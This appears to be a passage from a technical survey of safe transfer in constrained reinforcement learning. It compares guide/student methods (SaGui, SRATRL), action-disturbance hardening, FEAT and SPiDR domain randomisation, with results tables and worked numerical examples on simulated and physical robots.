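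Yang and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. In Static, a simple robot must avoid one hazard, and nothing changes between episodes. In Semi-Dynamic, a car-like robot faces four hazards and four fragile vases in fixed positions, but the goal moves. Dynamic has eight hazards and one vase, and every object moves between episodes. The budgets for the three tasks are 5, 8 and 25, respectively.

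Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, each trained both from scratch and from weights pre-trained on the movement bonus. As an upper bound, they also included Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), in which an expert already trained on the target task takes over when the student becomes unsafe. The pre-trained agents and EGPO's expert had the same observations as in the target task, including the goal sensor, but the guide did not.

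Only EGPO and SaGui with control-switch kept the average cost within the budget throughout training. Agents learning from scratch exceeded the budget at the start in every task, and in Dynamic neither SAC-Lagrangian nor CPO became safe. SaGui with linear decay was unsafe in Semi-Dynamic and Dynamic. Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to a lack of early data from the student's own actions. The decay schedule also transfers control to the student whether or not the student is ready.

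These results are averages over ten runs, so they don't show that every run stayed within the budget. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues claim only that the method prevents almost all violations.

SaGui with control-switch soon earned about as much reward as EGPO, despite having no expert for the target task. Yang and colleagues show this in learning curves but don't say how many steps it took. The curves also exclude the steps needed to train the guide, which Yang and colleagues justify by arguing that the guide can be reused, spreading those steps over many tasks.

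They also tested each student without its guide. SaGui with control-switch was the only method whose student became both safe and successful in all three tasks. EGPO's student did not become safe, so it would still need its expert. These tests ran for 100 episodes after each round of training, and their costs don't count towards the cost of training. On a physical robot, such tests could cause the violations that the guide prevents, so a designer would need some other way to decide when the student can act alone.

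To find out which parts of the method matter, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time in the Static task:

| Change | Safety during training | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt guide without the movement bonus | Safe | Needs more steps to perform well |
| Fixed or steadily falling weight on imitation | Safe | Improves more slowly |
| Only the guide acts | Safe | Fails to find a safe, optimal policy |
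| Only the student acts | Unsafe at first | Becomes safe and performs about as well as with SaGui |

Safety at the start of training therefore comes from letting the guide act, while the movement bonus and the adaptive imitation mainly speed up learning. The student also has to act for itself, because it can't learn to solve the task from the guide's data alone. But Static has only one hazard, in a fixed position, so the importance of each component might differ in a harder task.

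### A version for highway lane changes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, apply the same approach to a car that has to reach the rightmost lane of a simulated highway. At each step, the car can move left or right, accelerate, brake or keep its speed. They first train a guide, which they call the teacher, in a simpler highway environment with a reward for distance travelled. The target task adds rewards for speed and for approaching the rightmost lane, and a penalty for collisions.

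The cost depends on the gap to nearby vehicles. It is zero if the car would need at least 1.2 seconds to cover the gap at its current speed, and rises to 1 as the gap closes. At 20 m/s, the cost is zero for gaps of at least 24 metres and 0.25 for a gap of 18 metres. This cost works better than Safety Gym's with a rule that reacts to harm, because it can rise before a collision and give the teacher time to act.

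Huang and colleagues want to prevent negative transfer, which can occur when the teacher's habits don't suit the target traffic. Their method, SRATRL, has three components for this purpose. One is an adjustable threshold τ for the teacher's intervention. The teacher takes over for the rest of the episode when the cost of a step exceeds τ, whereas SaGui intervenes at any positive cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the threshold:

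τ ← τ + 0.5 × (reference intervention rate − recent intervention rate)

A reference rate of 5% worked best. If the teacher has recently controlled 25% of steps, τ falls by 0.1 and the teacher intervenes sooner. If it has controlled 1%, τ rises by 0.02. This rule can reinforce itself, because a higher threshold leads to fewer interventions, which raise the threshold again even if the student hasn't become safer. A fixed maximum for τ limits this effect.

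Another component changes the reward critic's target to

r + λ log π_teacher(a | s) + γ V(s′)

where V(s′) is the predicted value of the next state, including SAC's bonus for randomness. With λ = 0.5, an action that the teacher takes 80% of the time loses 0.1, and one that it takes 5% of the time loses 1.5. The critic thus learns to give lower values to actions that the teacher avoids, and the effect weakens as the student becomes safe. This is the same imitation term as in SaGui.

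The remaining component gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to take, using the same bounded probability ratio as SaGui. The main new elements are therefore the adjustable threshold and the share of teacher data in each training batch, which falls as interventions become rarer.

The table shows the results in medium traffic after 500,000 training steps. The last row is for a student that had a teacher with a fixed intervention rule but none of the three components.

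| Policy | Reward | Cost | Crashes | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |
| EGPO | 44.6 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.7 |
| Copied teacher weights | 44.6 | 0.84 | 3% | 20.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian from scratch | 43.6 | 1.69 | 8% | 20.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian from scratch | 42.5 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.3 |
| Teacher alone | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Fixed intervention only | 37.3 | 0.75 | 39% | 20.1 |

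SRATRL had 75% fewer crashes than PPO-Lagrangian and drove 6.9% faster, averaged over light, medium and heavy traffic. The teacher alone was about as safe as the final student but earned much less reward, so the student did more than copy it.

The student with only fixed intervention crashed far more often than the agents that learned without a teacher. This looks like negative transfer and suggests that a safe teacher can produce an unsafe student if the algorithm handles the teacher's data badly. Removing a single component did less damage. In medium traffic, the crash rate was 6% without the adjustable threshold, 5% without the weighting of the teacher's actions, and 2% without the change to the critic's target. Huang and colleagues did not compare SRATRL with SaGui. The version without the adjustable threshold is the closest to SaGui, and by that comparison adjusting the threshold improved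 safety considerably.

Huang and colleagues make no formal claim that SRATRL satisfies a cost limit. They prove a bound on the difference in reward between the teacher and the mixture of teacher and student:

√2 (1 − ω) R_max √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the highest reward per step, and δ is the lowest probability that the student gives to any action. The coefficient ω measures how much of the difference between the two policies the interventions remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. With R_max = 1, δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.9, the bound is about 3,000, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. For the bound to be below 100 with the other values unchanged, ω would have to be above 0.996, so the teacher would have to be in control nearly all the time. The same derivation would work for costs, but the bound would be just as loose.

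The whole study took place in simulation, with rule-based models for the other drivers. In an additional test, Huang and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of real vehicles on a US highway. SRATRL's crash rate was 9% there, compared with 10% for copied teacher weights, 11% for EGPO and 15% for PPO-Lagrangian. Its average cost was 0.73, more than six times its cost in the simulated medium traffic. Recorded vehicles don't brake or make room for the simulated car, which may explain part of the increase. SRATRL still had the highest reward and the lowest cost, but its advantage in crashes over copying the teacher's weights had almost disappeared.

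## Training the guide for changed dynamics

A guide that keeps a robot safe in a simulator may fail if the real robot is heavier or its floor more slippery, and the safety theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't cover this case. Zubia and colleagues use the same guide and student setup, but they disturb the guide's actions while it trains. The guide must stay within the cost budget even when its commands don't have their usual effect, as can happen on a robot with a different mass or friction.

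### A set of possible dynamics

A designer rarely knows the target's dynamics exactly but may know a range, such as a payload between 0 and 5 kg. The uncertainty set U contains all the dynamics that the target might have, and a robust policy has to work under every one of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as a game in which the agent first chooses a policy and an adversary, "nature", then chooses the dynamics from the set. With a cost budget, the problem becomes

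max over π: min over P in U of R_P(π)  subject to  max over P in U of C_P(π) ≤ d

where R_P and C_P are the expected reward and cost under dynamics P. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) likewise evaluates both the objective and the constraint in their worst case. The two worst cases can be different dynamics.

Suppose "fast" in the fast/slow problem has a cost between 4 and 8, depending on the floor. A robust agent plans for 8 and plays "fast" with probability 0.125. Training with half the budget produced the same policy, but here the slack comes from a stated range of costs instead of a guessed margin. If the designer can't put an upper limit on the cost, the agent can't safely play "fast" at all.

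*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* notes that researchers usually work with rectangular sets, in which the dynamics of each state, or of each state and action, can vary independently. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), several transition probabilities may each take any value between 0.1 and 0.9. Independence simplifies the calculations but is too pessimistic for a robot, because it allows the robot to be heavy next to a hazard and light everywhere else, while a real payload weighs the same everywhere.

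Standard methods train the agent against the worst dynamics in the set, so the set must be known during training. According to *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for sim-to-real transfer, robust safe methods are provably safe but hard to scale. Zubia and colleagues assume that the set is unknown during training, because a designer often can't say how the real robot will differ.

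### Three ways to harden the guide

The guide still earns a bonus for moving around within its cost budget. Zubia and colleagues try three additions to its training, each with a strength α:

- **Random noise.** The robot executes (1 − α) times the guide's action plus α times a random Gaussian action.
- **An adversary.** The robot executes (1 − α) times the guide's action plus α times the action of a second policy, which learns to raise the total cost.
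- **An entropy bonus.** The guide receives an extra reward of −α log π(a|s) for unpredictable actions, as in SAC.

A disturbed action can have the same effect as changed physics. If the guide brakes with a throttle of −1 and the adversary applies +1, then at α = 0.29 the robot executes −0.71 + 0.29 = −0.42. Ignoring friction, it slows down as if it were 2.4 times as heavy. A guide that stays within its budget under this disturbance has to brake earlier. Random noise imitates extra mass less well, because its pushes tend to cancel out over many steps, whereas extra mass always slows braking.

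*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposed this blending adversary and compared it with one that takes full control of a step with probability α. Full control resembles a sudden push, while blending resembles a constant force or a change of mass. The paper proves that an agent trained against the full-control adversary solves a robust decision problem. The uncertainty set of this problem contains every mixture of 1 − α parts of the original dynamics and α parts of the dynamics under some other policy, with the rewards mixed in the same way. The designer therefore only has to set α, without listing the possible dynamics.

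However, this set contains only effects that the robot's own actions could produce. A robot that can only drive and steer never encounters a sideways gust of wind in this training. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

The role of α is also less clear for the blended adversary, which Zubia and colleagues use. When Tessler and colleagues tested a simulated hopping robot with masses it had not trained on, the full-control adversary worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blended adversary often did well too, but its results showed no clear relation to α and could change radically with small changes in the training settings. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds a bounded perturbation to the action without weakening the agent's own command.

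The case for an entropy bonus is that a policy with many ways of doing a task can still succeed when one of them stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate this with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. When they put an obstacle on the usual route, a policy trained without the bonus almost always hit it, while one trained with the bonus often went around it.

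Eysenbach and Levine also prove that training with the bonus maximises a lower bound on the worst-case reward over a set of dynamics. The size of this set is at least the policy's average entropy per step times the number of steps, so a larger bonus gives a larger set. But the result doesn't cover cost limits, and it requires the agent to train on a pessimistic version of the reward. They also find that the policy becomes robust only when the bonus is relatively large, which turned out to be a problem for the guide.

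### The robust-transfer theorem

Zubia and colleagues extend the theorem about the original guide to targets with different dynamics. They keep its conditions on the actions, the budgets and the mapping Ξ from target states to source states, and add two more. The target's uncertainty set must be bounded, meaning that no two dynamics in it differ by more than a fixed amount, and the set must stay bounded under the mapping.

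Under these conditions, there is a radius δ such that if the guide is safe in the source task under all dynamics within distance δ of the source's own, it is also safe in the target task under all dynamics in U.

To prove this, they take any target dynamics P from U and merge states as in the proof for the original guide, which gives dynamics P† on the source's states. The radius is the largest distance between any such P† and the source dynamics:

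δ = max over P in U of ‖P† − P_source‖

The maximum is finite because the set is bounded. Every P† lies within δ of the source dynamics, so the guide is safe under it. Merging states doesn't change expected cost, which gives

Q_target,P(s, a) = Q_source,P†(Ξ(s), a) ≤ d_source ≤ d_target

where Q is the guide's expected future cost. The first step also requires source and target to charge the same costs for the same situations, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition.

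For example, suppose a robot passing a hazard slides into it with a probability of 2% in the simulator and between 2% and 7% in reality, and nothing else differs. If the distance is the largest difference in any probability, δ is 0.05. With a cost of 1 per slide and a budget of 2, a guide trained only for the simulator could pass hazards 100 times per episode, while a guide that is safe over the whole radius could pass them at most 28 times. The second guide also has to allow for a 5% chance of sliding in places where the real robot never slides, because the radius covers every change of that size, not just the one that occurs.

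### Choosing the radius and the noise

The theorem doesn't give the designer a value for the radius δ, because δ depends on the target's uncertainty set, which is unknown while the guide trains. Requiring the set to be bounded doesn't help much either. If the distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, no two dynamics can differ by more than 1, so every set is bounded and a radius of 1 always suffices, but a guide that is safe over this radius would have to be safe under all possible dynamics.

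There may also be no policy that is safe over the required radius. Zubia and colleagues suggest searching for the largest smaller radius that has one, and expect a cautious guide to reduce violations even without the full guarantee. They add that the problem is easy to solve when some action has zero cost, as in their experiments. This works for a robot at rest in a clear spot, but a robot already sliding towards a hazard may not be able to stop in time.

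Zubia and colleagues cite proofs that a training disturbance of size α makes a policy robust over some radius δ, but the exact relation between α and δ is known only in special cases. A designer therefore can't calculate which noise level would prepare the guide for, say, a robot 50% heavier than the simulated one, and has to train guides with different values of α and test them.

### Tests with different masses and frictions

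Zubia and colleagues ran such tests in three pairs of source and target tasks built with Safety-Gymnasium. The robot can drive forwards and backwards and steer, and it incurs costs for touching hazards, vases or the surrounding walls. The first task has a cost budget of 5 and one hazard in the centre. The second has a budget of 8 and five hazards that move between epochs. The third has a budget of 25 and contains eight hazards and eight vases, which also move. The target tasks add a goal and a sensor for it.

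They tested eight values each for the robot's mass and friction, from half to one and a half times the source values, for 64 combinations. A heavier robot changes its velocity more slowly, and one with less friction takes longer to slow down. They first tested the guides without a goal or a student under all 64 combinations.

With the source's own mass and friction, most guides learned a safe policy and earned about the same movement bonus, but those with an entropy bonus of 0.1 or more failed to learn a useful policy. This is a problem for the entropy method, because the robustness Eysenbach and Levine describe requires a large entropy bonus.

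The table compares guides trained without noise to guides trained with random noise of 0.29. The worst cost is the highest expected cost among the 64 combinations, and the average is over all 64.

| Source task | Budget | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, noise 0.29 | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, noise 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 316.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 moving hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 268.6 | 18.1 |
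| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.3 | 168.2 |

In the first task, training the guide with noise reduced the worst cost from 161 times the budget to below the budget. In the second, the worst cost fell by almost 90% but was still 12 times the budget. In the third, it rose from 21 to 34 times the budget. The guide trained with noise was therefore safe under all the tested dynamics only in the first task, which was the simplest.

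Across all the published results for the three methods, only two guides stayed within the budget in their worst case, both trained with random noise for the task with one hazard. In the other two tasks, no guide met the budget even on average over the 64 combinations. The best worst-case cost in each task was lower with random noise (2.3, 91.3 and 89.7) than with an adversary (38.5, 211.4 and 166.4), even though the adversary pushes in the most harmful direction.

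Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the noise level from these numbers, because each comes from a single batch of guides. The costs don't fall steadily as the noise increases. In the first task, a guide trained with noise of 0.12 had a worst cost of 873.5, higher than the 805.1 without noise. A guide with an entropy bonus of practically zero should be about as unprepared as the one without noise, but its worst cost in the same task was 147.4. The two may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that chance plays a large part. The tests do support the more limited claim that some of these guides were more robust than others.

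### Safe guides that teach badly

A robust guide is useful only if it also keeps a student safe. Zubia and colleagues formally define the best guide as the one with the best safety jump-start under the worst dynamics, provided the student still learns fast enough. They can't train the guide for this goal directly because it has no access to the target, so they train it to be safe on its own instead.

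The relative jump-start is the percentage change in the student's cost compared with an agent learning from scratch, so −100% is ideal and a positive value means that the guide raised the cost. The guide with noise of 0.29 from the first task had a worst cost of only 3.2 on its own. With a student that samples its actions from a distribution, its worst jump-start was +195%, which almost tripled the student's cost. A guide trained with noise of 0.06 had a worst cost of 843.2 on its own but a slightly better worst jump-start, +180%. Averaged over all masses and frictions, each guide reduced the student's cost by a little under 20%.

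The jump-start covers only the first epoch, when the student has had little time to learn from the guide, so it depends mostly on how well the guide gets the student out of unsafe states. With control-switch, the guide takes over only after a cost has occurred, possibly in the middle of a hazard. A guide that stood still there would incur another cost at every remaining step, while an untrained agent might wander out by chance. The guide with noise of 0.29 moved around in its source task, but like the original guide, it may have had little practice in such states.

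The conference paper and an earlier version differ on how long the guide keeps control. In the conference paper, it acts for the rest of the episode. In the earlier version, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024), the student takes over again as soon as the cost returns to zero. Both versions report the same costs and jump-starts, so it is unclear which rule the experiments used.

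Zubia and colleagues also used DDPG to train students with deterministic policies, which output a single action for each state. They argue that these students are harder to protect because they tend to repeat the same action and can drive themselves into a state from which the guide can't recover, whereas a random student is more likely to do something else first. To reduce the problem, they trained the deterministic student with a noise level of 0.75, which gave noise three times the weight of the student's own choice.

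The published jump-starts nevertheless favour the deterministic students. With the same guide from the first task, the worst jump-start was −63% for the deterministic student and +195% for the random one, and the other guides show a similar gap. The heavy noise may have more than offset the problem, so the results don't show how a deterministic student would fare without it. Another possible reason is that jump-starts are relative, so the guide has more to improve if a deterministic agent has a higher cost when it learns from scratch.

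### Training a student on a heavy, slippery robot

For a full training run, Zubia and colleagues used the task with five moving hazards. They made the robot 1.5 times as heavy as in the source and halved its friction, the combination that gave guides the highest average cost. They compared a student taught by the guide with noise of 0.29, a student taught by a guide trained with Yang and colleagues' original method, and an agent that learned from scratch.

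With the hardened guide, the safety jump-start was close to −100%, so the guide and student together were safe almost from the first epoch. The student also earned much more reward at the start than the one with the original guide. According to the 2024 version, the student with the non-robust guide eventually reached a similar strategy but took longer. Hardening therefore helped mainly early in training, when an unprepared agent does the most harm.

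This is the most direct evidence that hardening a guide can prevent violations while a student learns under changed dynamics. However, it comes from one task and one combination of mass and friction, and Zubia and colleagues picked the hardened guide after seeing how well it did alone. In the separate jump-start tests, guides with this noise level in this task had a worst jump-start of −56% with a deterministic student and +86% with a random one. If these tests used the same guide, either it did worse with some other mass and friction than with the supposedly hardest combination, or the results vary considerably between runs. All the experiments were run in simulation, and the target differed from the source only in the goal, mass and friction.

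### Noisy sensors after transfer

A target can also differ from the source in what the agent observes. In *Free-Energy Advantage Functions for Policy Transfer to Noisy Environments with Safety Constraints* (2023), Haritz and Liebig moved a policy trained with accurate sensors to an environment with noisy ones. Zubia and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this change, because it requires a fixed mapping from target states to source states, and with noisy sensors the same state can produce a different reading each time.

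Haritz and Liebig propose two criteria for judging transfer under constraints. The first is the total cost of an agent with transferred knowledge divided by that of an agent without it. The second is how often the first agent exceeds a cost threshold compared with the second. Either criterion can also be used to compare two transfer methods. Unlike the safety jump-start, both cover all of target training, not just its beginning.

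They tested their method on HalfCheetah, with a cost based on the body angle at which the runner falls over and can't get up. The agent trained with CPO for 2,500 iterations without noise. In the target, they multiplied each sensor reading by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.1, a reading of 10 typically ends up between 9 and 11, while a reading of 0 stays 0.

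One agent then continued training with ordinary CPO for 1,000 iterations. The other used FEAT, which adds a penalty for departing from the source policy:

(1/β) log( π_target(a|s) / π_source(a|s) )

A small β keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. If β is 1 and the new policy takes an action with probability 0.8 where the old one had 0.2, the penalty is 1.4. The purpose is to stop the agent from changing a working policy in response to unreliable readings. (The published update maximises the sum of cost and penalty, where the stated purpose requires minimising it, apparently a sign error.)

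| Sensor noise σ | Cost threshold | Iterations over the threshold, CPO | Iterations over the threshold, CPO with FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02: no sign of falling | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.15: unsteady but not falling | 86.7% | 32.3% |

FEAT reduced violations by about half at lower noise and by almost two thirds at higher noise. But doubling the noise increased FEAT's violations about ninefold, even though Haritz and Liebig had relaxed the threshold. They concede that neither algorithm is robust enough to guarantee safety at higher noise levels. Both agents started from a pre-trained policy, so the experiment compares two ways of continuing after transfer and doesn't show how much the transfer itself helped. Unlike a guide made robust in the source task, FEAT adapts only in the target task, where its violations count.

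## Training in randomised simulators with a penalty for their disagreement

In domain randomisation, the agent trains in many copies of the simulator at once, each with settings such as mass, friction and motor strength drawn at random from a plausible range. This prepares the policy for changes in settings that the designer can list, unlike action noise, which can harden a policy against changes that nobody has specified. Robotics researchers use domain randomisation widely because the learning algorithm stays the same and a graphics processor can run thousands of copies in parallel.

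With a cost limit, the agent looks for the policy with the highest average reward across the randomised simulators, among policies whose average cost stays within the limit. Work by As and colleagues shows that this policy can still break the limit on the real system. Their method, SPiDR (short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), aims for safe zero-shot transfer by adding a penalty to the cost of each action. The penalty grows with the differences between the simulators' predictions of what the action will do.

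### Why a limit on the average can fail

Suppose "fast" in the fast/slow problem costs 2 in half of the simulators and 6 in the other half. Its average cost is 4, so the agent chooses it with probability 0.25 and meets the budget of 1 on average. If the real robot resembles the simulators where "fast" costs 6, the expected cost is 1.5.

The limit can also fail because every simulator is wrong in the same way. As and colleagues construct an example with a single decision between a risky and a cautious action. Either action can lead to a state with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither. In one version, the probability of reaching the costly state in every simulator is 55% for the risky action and 50% for the cautious one. The real probabilities are 60% and 55%.

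With γ = 0.9, the discounted costs in the costly state add up to 9. The risky action therefore has an expected cost of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 in simulation and 0.60 × 9 = 5.4 in reality. If the cost limit is 4.95, the agent takes the risky action because it earns more reward, and exceeds the limit in reality. Only the cautious action, with a cost of exactly 4.95 in reality, stays within the limit.

Averaging over more simulators doesn't help in this example, because they all share the error. As and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated race car. They widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator. They note that a wider range could improve safety for some problems.

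### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

The derivation of their bound uses V(s), the expected future cost from state s on the real system under a given policy. Suppose a robot spends its first t steps in a simulator and the rest in reality. Spending one more step in the simulator changes its expected cost only because the robot may arrive in a different state.

Let D be the distance between the simulated and real next states. If the next state is random, D is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, one more simulated step changes the expected cost by at most γLD, discounted by γᵗ.

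Moving the whole run from reality to the simulator, one step at a time, changes the cost by at most the sum of these amounts. Because the weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), this gives

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance

The average distance covers all simulators and steps, with more weight on early steps. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average distance of 0.01, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.99.

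In the example with the risky action, the bound is exact. The dynamics differ only at the first step, where the distance is 0.05 if the two possible outcomes are one unit apart. The future cost is 10 in one outcome and 0 in the other, so L is 10. The extra cost is therefore at most 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, and adding this to 4.95 gives the real cost of 5.4.

The constant L is harder to justify on a robot. As and colleagues assume that it exists for every policy, but the future cost may jump where a few millimetres are the difference between a car passing an obstacle and hitting it. In such places, L is very large, and so is the bound.

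### The size of the penalty

If the agent knew the distance D for every state and action, it could add a penalty of γLD to the cost of each step and keep the total within the budget. The penalty has to be this size because its discounted sum equals the extra cost in the bound.

The published formula sets the per-step penalty to γLD/(1 − γ), where D is the largest distance between any simulator and reality. This is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The bound includes that factor to convert an average over steps into a total, but the agent already sums the per-step penalties, so the published formula applies the factor twice.

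With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and a distance of 0.01 at every step, the correct penalty is 0.0099 per step, or 0.99 in total. The published penalty is 0.99 per step, or 99 in total, which is almost as large as the highest possible total cost of 100 when the cost per step is at most 1.

This error makes the policy more cautious, so the safety theorem of As and colleagues still holds, and a policy that meets the budget with the penalty included also meets it on the real system. But an oversized penalty can leave the agent without any acceptable policy. In the example, the correct penalty of 0.45 rules out the risky action but allows the cautious one, whose simulated cost rises from 4.5 to 4.95 and just meets the budget. The published formula gives a penalty of 4.5, which rules out both actions.

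The mistake matters little in practice, because nobody knows L or D before using the real system. SPiDR replaces the whole penalty with an estimate from simulation and a weight that the designer tunes.

### How SPiDR estimates the gap

SPiDR collects its training data as follows:

1. Draw the settings for many simulators that will run in parallel, and for each of them a further n sets of settings.
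2. In each simulator, let the policy choose an action in the current state.
3. Calculate the next state with the simulator's own settings, and also with each of the n further sets, always starting from the same state and action.
4. Calculate the variance of the n predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, and add up these variances to get v(s, a).
5. Store c(s, a) + λ_p v(s, a) as the cost of the step, and continue from the next state that the simulator's own settings produced.

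Any algorithm for constrained problems can then learn from these data. The weight λ_p sets the degree of pessimism. It is separate from the Lagrange multiplier λ, which the algorithm still adjusts if it uses one.

Suppose a robot brakes hard and four simulators predict speeds of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s after the next step. The variance is 0.0125, so a penalty weight of 20 adds 0.25 to the cost. If the robot keeps rolling and the predictions are 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01 m/s, the penalty is only 0.0005. The agent can still brake hard, but doing so uses part of its cost budget.

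In a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, v was generally larger for stronger actions. It peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push can make the pole fall either way. On a simulated four-legged robot, As and colleagues saw v rise sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

The estimate adds up variances in different units, so measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres makes that component count 10,000 times as much. It also grows with the square of the differences, while the bound depends on the distance itself. If the true gap is proportional to the spread of the predictions, a weight that is just large enough for a spread of 0.1 gives a penalty ten times too small for a spread of 0.01.

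### Errors that all simulators share

The estimate v measures how much the simulators differ from each other, but the theorem requires a penalty at least as large as their difference from reality. If none of the simulators includes tyre slip, they may all predict the same path through a bend, and v will then be small however far the real car slides.

In the example with the risky action, all the simulators have the same dynamics, so v reflects only the randomness of the outcome. It is 0.2475 for the risky action and 0.25 for the cautious one, so the cautious action gets the slightly larger penalty. With λ_p = 1, the best policy within the penalised budget still takes the risky action about 45% of the time, at a real cost of 5.15. Only λ_p = 1.8 gives the right answer, because a smaller weight leaves the policy unsafe and a larger one leaves no acceptable policy. This value cannot be determined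 from the simulators.

As and colleagues relate the two kinds of difference by assuming that reality is close to the average of the simulators. They prove that, with high probability,

largest distance to reality ≤ C₁ v + C₂ ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where ε limits how far the real dynamics and each simulator may be from the average simulator, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. More predictions per step shrink the last two terms but not the one with ε, which includes the shared error. The proof also assumes a minimum spread in the predictions, so a large enough λ_p can cover this term too. Calculating that weight, however, requires knowing ε and thus how wrong the simulators are. The constants also depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

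The estimate did better in experiments than this analysis suggests. When As and colleagues compared training and test costs in six simulated tasks, the average penalty exceeded the difference in every task, though only barely for a walking humanoid. In one task, the training simulators shared a substantial error, because a race car learned with a simple model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground and was tested with one that includes them.

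SPiDR may have worked there because hard acceleration and steering probably increase the disagreement between simulators with different throttle settings, and they also make real tyres slip. Penalising the disagreement therefore discourages slipping too. The penalty would not help with an error unrelated to the randomised settings, such as an obstacle in the wrong place on the map.

### Choosing the pessimism weight

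For their physical robots, As and colleagues first measure the typical size of v in simulation. They then consider weights that make the penalty about as large as the highest single-step cost. Finally, they test policies on the real system, starting with the largest weight and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

The last step needs real trials, so only the first deployment is strictly zero-shot. It is safe if the initial penalty weight is large enough, and judging that requires prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. Later trials lower the weight to recover reward, but each reduction also shrinks the safety margin, and lowering the weight too far causes the real robot to violate a constraint.

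On the physical race car, the tested weights were 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65. A weight of 45 kept the cost within the limit and still let the car reach its goal. In a simulated balancing task, a single weight of 0.6 was enough for several ranges of motor strength, though it reduced the reward somewhat. Such a large difference between the weights is expected because v depends on the units and speeds in each task.

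A designer could also leave the cost unchanged and train with a smaller budget, as in the fast/slow problem. As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0 on the physical race car. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the learning algorithm didn't find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A smaller budget also requires the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty falls mainly on actions with uncertain outcomes.

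### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The race car was a small remote-controlled vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. The cost assigned to a collision increased with the car's speed. As et al. trained each policy entirely in simulation and then ran it five times on the car.

On the real car, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit. Ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it by a wide margin, even though its policies had met the limit in simulation. It also earned less reward, because the car often drove past the goal. SPiDR's policies avoided this by driving more slowly.

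The other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its legs can hit each other before any joint reaches its mechanical limit, so each step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint went beyond 75% of its maximum angle in either direction. In ten trials per policy, SPiDR again met the cost limit, while domain randomisation again met it only in simulation. Both lost a similar amount of reward when they moved to the real robot. Replacing SAC with PPO gave the same pattern.

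These trials are more direct evidence of safe transfer than a test in a second simulator, but there are few of them. If a policy had a serious collision in one run out of ten, there would be a 59% chance of seeing no such collision in five trials and a 35% chance in ten.

On the Go1, the researchers also tested RAMU, which Queeney and Benosman introduced in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). RAMU changes the critics instead of the cost. For each action, it gives more weight to the possible dynamics that lead to higher costs or lower rewards. For instance, if the predicted future costs under four possible dynamics are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the plain average is 5, but a critic that averages the worse half uses 7.

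Queeney and Benosman prove that their method, RAMU, is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution over possible dynamics within a set of distributions. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) points out that this is a weaker requirement than planning for the worst single dynamics. In that paper's simulated tests, RAMU was safe in 80% of the test environments, compared with 87% for a method that plans for the worst dynamics, but RAMU earned slightly more reward.

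On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials without falling. As and colleagues used RAMU's default settings and trained it in a single simulator, as in the original version. They didn't test RAMU with domain randomisation, but suspect that its absence caused most of the falls. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of SPiDR's penalty from that of training in many simulators.

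### Six simulated tasks

The tests of SPiDR by As and colleagues also covered six simulated tasks: the race car, a navigation task from Safety Gym called PointGoal2, the cart and pole, and three walking or running robots. In every task except the race car, the test environments differed from training in settings that had stayed fixed during training, such as pole length or the friction under a robot's feet. For example, the running robot trained with different motor strengths but never on slippery ground.

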